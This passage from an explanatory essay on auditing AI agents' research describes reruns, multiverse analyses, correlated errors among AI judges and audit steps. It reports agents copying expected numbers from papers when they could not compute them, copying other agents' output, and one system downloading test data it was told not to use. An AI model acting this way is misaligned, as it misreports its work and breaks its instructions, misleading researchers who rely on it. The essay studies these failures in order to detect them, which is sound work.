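Critics also doubt that the horizons apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data OpenAI released on real research tasks inside the company. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

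METR's newest results give that explanation some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

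Software tests and long practice on checkable problems will probably keep reducing the errors that make a program crash or fail a test. Errors of judgment, such as miscoding California's counties, may disappear more slowly.

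## What rerunning or repeating an analysis can show

A researcher who doubts an agent's result can have the work repeated in three ways, and agents make this easy. The researcher can rerun the same code on the same data, ask another agent for a fresh analysis of the same question, or run a multiverse analysis, which estimates the result under every combination of defensible choices. Suppose an agent reports that mail ballots raise turnout by 2 points. A rerun shows whether its code produces that number, a fresh analysis shows whether another analyst gets it too, and a multiverse analysis shows how much the estimate changes with the definition of turnout, the comparison counties or the model.

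| | Design error | Implementation error | Reporting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Stays hidden, because the code repeats the choice | Stays hidden, unless it stops the code from running elsewhere | Appears when the output lacks a number that the paper reports |
| Fresh analysis | Appears if the new analyst chooses differently | Appears if the new analyst doesn't make the same mistake | Appears if similar estimates lead to a different conclusion |
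| Multiverse | Appears if the listed options include a better one | Usually stays hidden, because one script runs every version | Appears when the paper claims a robustness that the estimates lack |

All three produce differences, and a person or another check still has to work out which answer is right.

### Running the same code again

Many published papers have failed even this test. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) examined 384 papers, eight a year from each of three leading political science journals for 2010 to 2025. Their workflow downloads a paper's data and code, repairs problems such as broken file paths, runs everything and logs every regression. It then reads the coefficients in the paper's tables and looks for each one in the log, rounded to the same number of decimals. Claude directs the process and interprets error messages, but fixed scripts do all the computing.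 If the model wrote new estimation code whenever something failed, a match would not show that the original code worked.

Xu and Yang could fully reproduce 29.6% of papers from before the journals adopted a transparency policy, in 2015 or 2016, and 79.8% of later ones. Other things changed in those years too, so the policy may not explain the whole increase. But nearly all the failures came from missing or restricted data. When the workflow could obtain the files, it fully reproduced 237 of 251 papers (94%). The test covers only the coefficients, so a paper with the wrong standard errors could pass. People reviewed the failures, which helps avoid failing sound papers but does less to catch faulty ones that passed.

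Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested whether agents can do this job without fixed scripts in *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In 211 tasks, the correct answer is the result people got all three times they ran the code. In the other ten, data or code is missing, and the correct answer is that the result can't be reproduced from the available files.

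Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Codex gave no answer in 17.8% of tasks, often because it couldn't install a missing package or fix a file path. A researcher would notice those failures, but about one in four of the answers Codex did give was wrong, and those errors are harder to notice.

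Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the published paper added to the files. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. But on the impossible tasks, each run three times, accuracy fell to 63.3% for Claude Code (11 errors in 30 runs) and 90.0% for Codex (3 errors in 30). The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it.

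This makes the gain in overall accuracy suspect as well. With the impossible tasks excluded, Claude Code's accuracy rose from about 93% to 96%. Some of that gain may be real, since a paper explains what its code is for. But on a reproducible task, an agent that copies the published number gives the same answer as one that computes it, so both get the same score. Alizadeh and colleagues also report that subtle wording in a prompt can push agents to search for analyses that confirm the published result. It is therefore safer to have an agent rerun the code without access to the paper or draft, and to compare the numbers afterwards with a script.

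Success at rerunning an old analysis is weak evidence that a new one is correct. In the 211 reproducible tasks, researchers had already chosen the definitions, written the code and published an answer, and the agent only had to make the code run. Claude Code passed the same kind of test in the vote-by-mail study but applied an outdated definition to the new elections.

A rerun is still worth the few minutes it takes, because it catches numbers left over from an earlier version of the code. It can also expose unrecorded steps. The agent that deleted less active users from a table later reported a return rate of 90% instead of 58%. If its saved script leaves out the deletion, a rerun from the original data gives 58%, and the mismatch shows that something happened in between. If the script includes the deletion, the rerun gives 90% again.

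### Asking for a fresh analysis

Some disagreement between analysts is normal, even among experts with the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) summarises three experiments with human analysts. Twenty-nine teams analysing one soccer dataset disagreed about the size and significance of an effect. Seventy-three teams studying immigration and social policy disagreed about the direction of an effect. In the #fincap project, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on the same market data, and their estimates varied between teams by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

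Albert Menkveld and his coauthors on #fincap named this variation the nonstandard error. It measures how much an estimate would vary with another analyst instead of another sample, and published confidence intervals leave it out. Suppose the middle half of the teams' estimates spans exactly one standard error, and the estimates follow a bell curve. The spread between teams then has a standard deviation of 0.74 standard errors, and the two kinds of uncertainty combine to

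√(1 + 0.74²) = 1.24

An interval that allowed for both would be about 24% wider than the published one.

Agents disagree too, though perhaps less than people. Huang, Menkveld and Yu gave agents the instructions that the #fincap teams had received. Menkveld (2026) explains in *AI "Errors"* that they call any difference between the agents' outcomes and the human teams' an AI error, with the human teams as the gold standard, and adds that this standard is open to debate. An error in this sense is a departure from what researchers usually do, which could itself be mistaken. LeCompte reports in *Differences in AI and Human Financial Research* that the estimates from 158 runs of GPT-5.2 had a narrower spread than the human teams' and different medians.

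Gao and Xiao ran a similar experiment with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trades and quotes for a large stock-market fund and tested six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had risen. The researchers kept the agents in separate containers because some agents in trial runs had found and copied other agents' output. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

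The agents measured volume in two ways. Those that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both results can be correct if the price rose by about 11% a year, because dollar volume is the number of shares times the price. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between agents. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but within each group the middle half spanned no more than 0.25.

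The two camps disagreed because the question was ambiguous, not because either had made a coding mistake. The fresh analyses exposed this ambiguity, which no rerun could have done. A researcher who sees such a split can decide which kind of volume the study is about and specify it in the design document. Taking a vote would be a poor substitute, because the result can depend on which model is used. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, so the majority said that volume had risen. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 OpenAI Codex agents, 34 counted shares, so a vote among them would presumably have gone the other way.

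A few repeats can also fail to reveal that runs sometimes take different paths. If 60% of runs take one path and 40% take the other, three runs will all take the same path 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and five runs will do so 9% of the time. If only one run in ten takes the second path, three runs will all take the same path 73% of the time.

The two Claude models also tended to use different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures how far one return predicts the next, while all the Opus agents used the variance ratio. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used relative changes, which 58% of the human teams in #fincap had used. Gao and Xiao think the wording of the agents' instructions may explain part of this. Whatever the cause, the agents' agreement does not show that the straight-line trend was the best method.

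Gao and Xiao also tested whether letting the agents read one another's work would resolve their differences. First, each agent received a written review from another AI and could revise its analysis. Many did, and 42% changed how they measured something, but the spread of results hardly changed. Then every agent saw the five reports with the highest ratings, and the spread fell by 80% to 99% within the groups that converged. Among agents measuring volume, 87% of those that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. This suggests imitation, since it is hard to see what argument could have persuaded both groups. An agent asked for a fresh analysis should therefore not see the first agent's results.

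In finance data, a disagreement over dollars and shares is easy to trace. Elsewhere, runs can disagree about the conclusion itself. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that when agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported it. The agents differed in their control variables, regression methods and standard errors. A researcher who ran only one of them would have received a finished report with no sign that another run might conclude the opposite.

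When a new agent repeats an analysis, what the comparison can show depends on what the agent was given. An agent given only the research question has to make its own design choices, and any of them could lead to a different result. An agent given the design document but not the code should get the same result as the original agent. If it doesn't, either one of the agents made an implementation error or the document left a choice unspecified. This second comparison is easier to interpret, but both analyses will share any design error in the document.

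### Varying every defensible choice

In a multiverse analysis, an analyst lists the choices behind a result and the defensible options for each, then estimates the result under every combination. This covers the options systematically instead of relying on different agents to happen to choose differently. With three definitions of turnout, two comparison groups and four sets of control variables, the mail-ballot study has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 versions. The share of versions that support the claim measures how much the claim depends on those choices.

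*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied this to 324 finance and accounting papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, such as laws that states adopted on different dates. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. For the median paper, an agent listed 26 choices with 215 options in total. If those options were spread evenly across the choices, they would allow about 7 × 10²³ combinations, far too many to run. A second agent therefore kept the four to eight choices it judged most important, dropped the options it considered invalid, and fixed the significance test before anyone had seen an alternative estimate. This left 192 versions of the analysis for the median paper and 62,409 across the whole study.

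On average, 25% of a paper's versions supported its claim, meaning that the estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. Judged by sign alone, 68% matched. A version can miss the p-value cutoff even when the claim is true, so the 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the claims are false. Suppose the estimate of a real effect is 1.9 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.06. If another defensible choice makes the standard error a quarter larger, the same estimate is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, the p-value rises to 0.13, and that version counts against the claim.

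The agents' own data are another reason for caution. For most papers they had to rebuild the dataset from the original sources, and they reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. They succeeded for 15 of the 18 claims where they found the authors' data or code, but for only 39% of the rest. Among the failed reproductions where Gao and Xiao could compare the number of observations, 87% differed from the original count by more than 1%. Average support was 41% for claims whose main estimate was reproduced and 14% for the others. That gap may partly reflect fragile papers and partly reflect agents that built the wrong sample.

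The method is most useful for finding the choice that a result depends on. For 50 of 306 claims, Gao and Xiao found a single choice that made the difference, with at least half the versions supporting the claim under one option and at most a tenth under another. One paper studied a state law with difference-in-differences. Its claim held in every version that used one modern estimator, in 81% with a second and in 2% with a third. A reader of that paper knows to ask a specialist about the choice of estimator. The papers did not discuss 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the claim.

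A multiverse can also expose reporting errors. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten papers from a management journal, using the papers' original data. Five of the papers gave an explicit assurance about an analytical choice or a diagnostic that the data did not support. One stated that clustering the standard errors at the level where the treatment was assigned did not change the results, but all its main estimates lost significance when the agents clustered them that way. Reading the paper could not have revealed this, and rerunning its code would not have either unless the code included that clustering.

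### Errors in the multiverse itself

In the finance study, one agent wrote a script that estimated every version of a result. A mistake in that script can affect all 192 versions at once and leave them looking consistent. Gao and Xiao therefore had a separate agent, the implementation auditor, compare each script with the approved options and the data. In its first round, the auditor found critical errors in 49 papers, about 15% of the sample, and serious errors in 186, even though recent models had written the scripts from detailed instructions.

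Other agents repaired all the critical errors before the results went forward, but 108 serious findings in 69 papers remained unresolved at the end. According to Gao and Xiao, 14 of these can change estimates, though their sentence could mean 14 findings or 14 papers. A separate review of the samples found that 246 papers had problems the agents could have fixed, and 115 papers still had at least one when the work finished. The remaining sample problems may matter more than the 14, because failed reproductions often had the wrong number of observations.

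Nobody independently checked the counts. The auditor was itself an agent, so some of its findings may be false alarms. The auditor was also not tested on planted mistakes to see how many it would catch, and each paper went through the pipeline only once.

A multiverse is also limited by its list of choices, since it can't cover an option that nobody thought of. Gao and Xiao had a model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the whole procedure on the ten management papers without seeing the first results. The two analyses reached the same overall verdict on six papers. On three of the other four, they used different significance tests. On the last, the first analysis allowed the groups of units to follow different trends over time, and 10% of its versions supported the claim. The second model's list did not include that control, and 46% of its versions supported the claim. Gao and Xiao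 recommend combining lists from several models, which is affordable at a median cost of $56 a paper.

A multiverse analysis could miss the mislabelled counties in the invented mail-ballot study in the same way. All 24 versions would use the wrong list unless someone had included the coding of the counties among the choices to vary. Their estimates would cluster around 2 points instead of the true 4, so the result would look robust.

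### What agreement between copies of one model is worth

Agreement among nine people who worked independently is strong evidence for their answer. Agreement among nine copies of one model is weaker evidence, because the copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. For example, six runs of the eye-disease analysis all dropped the same 184 eyes. The correlation between analysts' errors, written r, is 0 if knowing one analyst's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they always err together.

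A short calculation turns r into a number of votes. Suppose n analysts each make an error with variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is n × v plus a term for each ordered pair, which adds n × (n − 1) × r × v. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent analysts has variance v / m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent analysts the n are worth:

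m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine analysts and r = 0.44, m is 9 / 4.52, or about two. Adding more analysts hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1 / r, which is about 2.3 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the source of the often-repeated result that nine AI judges amount to two votes. The judges were models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The correlation was 0.44 in another test, in which the same models picked the better of two responses.

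The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

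Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people often disagreed too. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people chose the same answer.

Kohli tested different models, so the result doesn't directly measure how much copies of one model share errors. Two other studies come closer. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, compared 21 combinations of model and prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 between combinations from the same model family and at 0.34 between those from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

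| Judges | Average correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models judging sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, the same nine choosing between responses | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |

If every pair of judges in a panel had the correlation of 0.53 that *SynthAVE* found within families, nine judges would be equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise that to two. Using judges from different companies should help, but the studies differ on how much. Kohli found only slightly higher correlations within families than across them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. These studies measured only judges that gave short verdicts. The correlation between agents that carry out whole research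 projects could be higher or lower.

An average correlation also doesn't show how errors are spread across cases. In the sentence test, all nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. A tenth model would probably have been wrong on those 51 as well. When agents all agree about a researcher's one study, the researcher can't tell from their agreement whether they are all right or all wrong.

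Disagreement is more informative than agreement. When at least one of Kohli's judges dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% when all nine agreed. Several copies are therefore most useful for finding points of disagreement. If eight agents leave special elections out of the turnout data and one includes them, the design document probably doesn't mention special elections. The researcher can settle the question in one sentence, regardless of what the majority chose.

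## How to audit a finished pipeline

An audit can help settle the disagreements that repeated analyses expose. It traces a single finished study from its sources to its conclusions. The six steps in the table start with the design document, because a wrong definition there can make work on the later steps useless.

| Step | Errors it catches | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the design document against outside sources | Design errors | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
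| 2. Trace each headline claim back to the raw data | Reporting errors, and implementation errors that affect the claim | Results that the report leaves out |
| 3. Count rows and cases at every merge and filter | Implementation errors that lose or duplicate cases | Wrong values in the right number of rows |
| 4. Run the code on simulated data with a known effect | Implementation errors in recoding and estimation | Design errors that the simulation repeats |
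| 5. Rebuild the key variable and the main estimate | Design and implementation errors | Mistakes that both versions share |
| 6. Compare the log with the report | Reporting errors, such as undisclosed reruns | Anything the log did not record |

### How often published research contains errors

An error in an agent's study doesn't show that agents are worse than people. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) provides a human baseline. Researchers in this project, led by the Institute for Replication, re-examined 79 economics and 31 political science articles from leading journals, published in 2022 and 2023. They reproduced the published results 85% of the time and found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles (26% in economics and 16% in political science), though not every error changed a conclusion. Some articles used datasets with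 many duplicated observations or many wrong treatment labels. In others, the code used a different model from the one described in the text.

The true share of articles with errors is probably higher. Only about 30% of the articles came with raw data and the code that cleaned it, so many mistakes in data construction were undetectable, and the teams may have missed others. If a team had a 50% chance of noticing that an article contained an error, about half the articles would contain one. The sample also isn't random, since most teams chose their own article and all the journals require authors to share data and code. The teams spent an average of 13 days on each article, so a fair comparison with agents would need similar teams to spend about as long on each agent-written article.

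### Checking the design document

For each definition that could change the result, the auditor writes out the assumption behind it, such as "the comparison counties did not mail a ballot to every voter in 2024". The auditor then looks for evidence against that assumption in a source the agent didn't use, such as a county's election notice.

A good place to start is the cases coded as untreated, since a design document usually describes only the treated ones. In the vote-by-mail study, checking the 2024 election notice of any California county that Claude Code had coded as untreated would have exposed the error.

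Some definitions look reasonable only to someone outside the field. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents carry out research in rounds and separate audit agents examine the record. In a genetics project, the system had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene starting with "CD" went into one family. A later audit found that this made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. Treating every party with "Liberal" in its name as one party family would be a similar mistake in political science.

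### Tracing a claim back to the data

Next, the auditor lists the claims in the abstract and conclusion and traces each one back through the pipeline. One claim in an abstract might be that mail ballots raised turnout by 2 points, and by more in rural counties.

1. The auditor finds the number in a table: 2.1, with a standard error of 0.8. The table also has separate estimates for rural and urban counties, but no test of the difference between them. The claim about rural counties therefore goes beyond the results.
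2. The auditor finds the line of code that produced the 2.1 and the data file it read. The folder also contains a newer version of that file, in which the agent had corrected some county names. The published number comes from the old version.
3. The auditor reads how the code calculates turnout and compares this with the design document.
4. The auditor picks a few counties at random and looks up their turnout in the official returns.

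If the sentence doesn't match the table, the error is in reporting. If the problem arises earlier in the pipeline, it is an implementation error, or a design error if the code follows the design document.

Wording needs as much attention as numbers. Queen and colleagues tested their auditors by altering claims in eight ways, which a reader can use as a checklist. They changed a number or a sample size, inflated an effect, misstated the significance, the method or the validation, strengthened an interpretation, or removed a stated limitation.

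*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a famous case in which tracing a result revealed problems. A 2010 paper by Reinhart and Rogoff claimed that growth is sharply lower in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of GDP, and became central to debates about austerity. A graduate student who replicated the analysis showed that the result depended on a spreadsheet error, the exclusion of available observations and an unconventional way of weighting countries.

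An auditor should read the code even when it reproduces the published numbers, because it can still contradict the report in other ways. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 96 machine-learning projects by AI agents, each with a report and the code behind it. The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of those it contradicted the report in some other way. One report credited an improvement to a technique based on each case's estimated probability of treatment, but the code used a different technique and ran without trouble.

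### Counting rows and cases

Many implementation errors change the number of cases, so the auditor records the row count before and after every merge and filter. But a merge can also drop some rows and duplicate others without changing the total. Suppose an agent merges election returns for 58 counties and 8 elections (464 rows) with a file of population figures. One county is spelled differently in the second file, so its 8 rows disappear. Another county appears twice in the second file, so its 8 rows become 16. The merged file still has 464 rows but only 57 counties. The auditor should therefore also count the unmatched cases, duplicates and distinct counties.

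Duplicate rows can make a weak result look strong. If a faulty merge duplicates every row, the estimate stays the same but an ordinary standard error shrinks by a factor of √2. A result 1.5 standard errors from zero then appears to be 2.1 away, which is enough for statistical significance. Clustering the standard errors by county would prevent this, because all copies of a row fall in the same cluster.

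For each filter, the auditor should predict how many cases it will remove before checking the actual number, and should separately count the cases that fall exactly on the threshold. In the eye-disease experiment, counting those cases would have revealed the 184 missing eyes.

### Running the code on simulated data

Because nobody knows the true effect in real data, an auditor can test the pipeline on simulated data with a known effect. The simulated files should have the same format as the raw files, so that the test covers merging and recoding as well as the final regression. They should also contain awkward cases, such as people exactly at an age limit and codes like 999,996 that stand for a missing answer.

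Suppose the auditor creates 200 datasets in which mail ballots raise turnout by 4 points, and chance typically moves a single estimate by 1 point. The average of the 200 estimates should fall within about 0.14 points of 4 (2 / √200). An average of 3.5 would mean that the code or the method biases the estimate.

The auditor then sets the effect to zero and repeats the exercise. At the usual 5% level, about 10 of the 200 estimates should be significant, and the count should rarely fall below 4 or rise above 16. If 40 are significant, the standard errors are too small. A single simulated dataset could not reveal this, because one significant result might be due to chance.

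A simulation that copies the design document's list of treated counties can't expose a mistake in that list. But a person who knows which counties really mailed ballots can simulate turnout using those counties and let the code apply the document's list. If the document's list is wrong, the estimate will come out too low.

### Rebuilding the main result

An independent rebuild takes longer than the other steps but can catch more, as Straus's work on the vote-by-mail study showed. The auditor can save time by rebuilding only the main estimate and the most important variable, which is usually the treatment.

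*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports 23 cases in which teams rewrote a published analysis in other software. They found major differences in three and minor ones in ten. An auditor should therefore set aside time to explain mismatches, which may come from the software's default settings.

Kubota and colleagues have automated part of this work. Their prototype reads a paper and the codebook for its data, then writes and runs its own analysis code. A language model scores how closely the results match the published table, on a scale from 0 to 100, and describes the differences. The prototype revises its code until the score reaches 95 or it runs out of attempts. Kubota and colleagues tested it on a well-known sociology paper from 1996.

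Repeated revision is a weakness in an audit. If a paper doesn't specify how to treat missing answers, the system can try several treatments and keep the one that matches the published number, even if that number is wrong. The system's first attempt is better evidence because it wrote that code before comparing its results with the published ones. Later attempts are still useful for finding which choice produces the published figure.

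When a full rebuild is impractical, the auditor can check a random sample of cases against the original sources. If all 50 cases in a sample are correct, the true error rate is probably below 6%, since a rate of 6% would produce at least one error in the sample 95% of the time (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). A random sample can easily miss errors concentrated in a small group, such as the only three counties with a special election, so the auditor should sample such groups separately.

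### Comparing the log with the report

In the last step, the auditor compares three lists of analyses, from the design document, the log and the report, and looks for four kinds of mismatch.

- **Planned but never run.** One example is the comparison of periods that Claude Code skipped in the vote-by-mail study.
- **Run but not reported.** Some of these analyses are harmless dead ends. Others are results that weakened the claim.
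- **Reported but never run.** The agent may have invented the number or copied it from the published paper.
- **Run more than once.** The auditor compares the versions to see what changed, and whether the agent made the change before or after it saw the result.

The log can also reveal forbidden shortcuts. In one of Queen and colleagues' projects, the system had to predict the effects of protein mutations. An audit agent traced some saved predictions to test data that the system had downloaded despite instructions not to. The agent also identified the round in which the download happened, so the researchers could restore the project to its state before then and continue with stricter controls.

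The software that runs the agent should write the log automatically. The agent's own account can't replace the log, since the agent decides what to include in that account.

### Records to keep

Most of these checks are impossible if the agent returns only a paper and a final script. Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects and set aside 92 because the report, code, data or trained model was missing. In another project, a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page, so they could not rerun the full analysis. A project needs to keep the following records, and someone should check that the files open.

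- Every version of the design document, with dates, and every message from a person to the agent.
- The name and version of each model and software package, with the settings.
- The raw data exactly as the agent obtained them, with the source and date of each file.
- Every version of the code, linked to the step that used it.
- The complete log of commands and output, including failed commands and the work of any helper agents.
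- The summaries that replaced older parts of the agent's context.
- The intermediate datasets, with row counts before and after each merge and filter.
- Every estimate the agent computed, including those it didn't report.

Queen and colleagues' system saves its full state, and a readable version of that state, after every request to a helper agent. It keeps the code, data and figures in Git, a program that stores every version of a file, and labels each version with the round and the request. Their audit agents can normally read these records but not change them. When an auditor needs to run something new, it writes to a separate folder so that nobody confuses the audit's code with the original.

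### How well people find errors

A seven-hour audit by trained researchers misses most errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had up to seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science article, find coding errors and propose further checks. One group worked without AI, and another could use ChatGPT freely. The AI-led group could not read the article, data or code themselves and had to rely on ChatGPT.

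| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% is out of date, because the events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer agents are much better at rerunning published code. The finding about assisted teams may hold for longer. The assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may have made less effort when they could leave part of the responsibility to the AI. Nobody knows whether better models would close the gap.

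On average, a team missed 85% of the known errors in its article. Brodeur and colleagues' adjusted estimates imply miss rates of about 78% for human-only teams, 82% for assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams. Teams also reported an average of 0.68 errors that were not errors, with no clear difference between the groups. The participants had no reward for doing well, and some may have stopped early. Even so, if two or three researchers check a study for a day and find nothing, that is weak evidence that the study is correct.

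### How well AI auditors find errors

Queen and colleagues tested whether AI auditors could recognise false claims about a project that classified stars. For each of three AI research systems, they took 50 claims from the system's report and altered 25 to make the results look better. They did this five times, with a different selection of claims each time. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then checked every claim against the system's records.

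For DiscoveryAgent's own records, the auditor's average F1 score was 0.965 out of 1. Each report had 25 altered claims among 50, so this score means about two mistakes per report, counting both missed alterations and false alarms. When the auditor had only the report, its score fell to 0.268, which means it caught at most about eight of the 25 altered claims. An auditor that marked every claim as false would have scored 0.667.

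The records also had to be easy to search. One report by a general coding agent was altered to remove a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors given this report missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

The auditor in this test received a specific sentence and had to find the record that confirmed or contradicted it. That is much easier than finding the first mistake in a long run, which Rahman and colleagues' AI judges mostly failed to do. The test was also limited to reporting errors, since the altered claims contradicted the project's own records.

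Real reports should also contain fewer false claims, which makes each alarm less reliable. Suppose the auditor wrongly flags 4% of sound claims. In a report with 48 sound claims and 2 false ones, it would raise about two false alarms, so even if it caught both errors, only about half of its alarms would be right.

In a second experiment, Queen and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers a paper with 36 seeded errors and an hour to review it. Four had only the paper and the code, and were not allowed to use AI. The other four also had the project's saved records and an audit agent that could answer questions about them. Reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 seeded errors, compared with 0.25 for those without it.

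Queen and colleagues describe this as 14 times as many errors, but that ratio depends on a single error, since an average of 0.25 among four people means that one person found one. If one more person had found one, the ratio would have been 7. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the difference came from the audit agent rather than from the saved records or AI help in general. Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer missed 90% of the seeded errors.

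False alarms are harder to judge in this experiment. In the group with the audit agent, 19 of the 33 findings matched no seeded error, compared with 20 of the 21 in the other group, but some of these may have been real errors that nobody had planted. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error and withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure.

Shen and colleagues give clearer figures for false alarms. They built ReAgent, a system that lists the claims in a report, looks for the code behind each one and runs the experiments. In their set of 96 agent-written projects, people had found at least one contradiction between report and code in 28. The table shows how well ReAgent and two other systems, all using GPT-5.4, identified those 28 projects by reading the code. The false-alarm figures are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

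| System | Flawed projects flagged (of 28) | Sound projects flagged (of 68) | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 59% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 29% |
| Static-Audit, adapted from an earlier method | 28 | 66 | 30% |

Static-Audit flagged almost every project, including all the flawed ones. Codex flagged 68% of the flawed projects and 69% of the sound ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart. ReAgent did much better, but two in five of the projects it flagged had been labeled sound. Some of those flags may have been right, because the people who labeled the projects could have missed a contradiction. They started from problems suggested by three Claude models, although they also inspected the projects in which no model had found anything.

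ReAgent checks whether a report agrees with its code, so a project with the same wrong definition in both would pass. The projects also come from one AI system for machine-learning research, so ReAgent's accuracy on social science could be quite different.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Since every auditor misses errors, an audit should end with an estimate of how many are left. Seeded errors provide one. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in a copy of the study, and the checker finds 12 of them along with 9 real ones. The checker caught 12 / 20 = 60% of the planted errors. If the checker also caught 60% of the real ones, then

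real errors = 9 / 0.6 = 15

and six are still unseen.

With only 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the number of real errors could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 25.

The method also assumes that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. A wrong digit in a table is easy to plant and fairly easy to find, but an outdated definition of treatment is hard to plant and hard to find. If the checker finds only 30% of real errors, the nine findings imply 30 errors instead of 15. The planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes that agents have actually made, in roughly the same mix. The checker must not know which errors are planted, and someone must remove false alarms from the nine findings before the calculation.

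Detection rates can be so low that finding no errors is weak evidence that a paper has none. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the audit agent found about 10% of the planted errors, and reviewers with only the paper and code found 0.7%. If a paper contained ten errors, all equally hard to find and detected independently, a reviewer with the audit agent would miss all ten 36% of the time (0.903¹⁰), and a reviewer with only the paper and code would miss all ten 93% of the time (0.993¹⁰).

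Two auditors can produce an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second auditor found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If the second auditor found half of all the errors, the 10 findings are half of the total:

total errors = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the auditors found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors out of an estimated 20, so about 4 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

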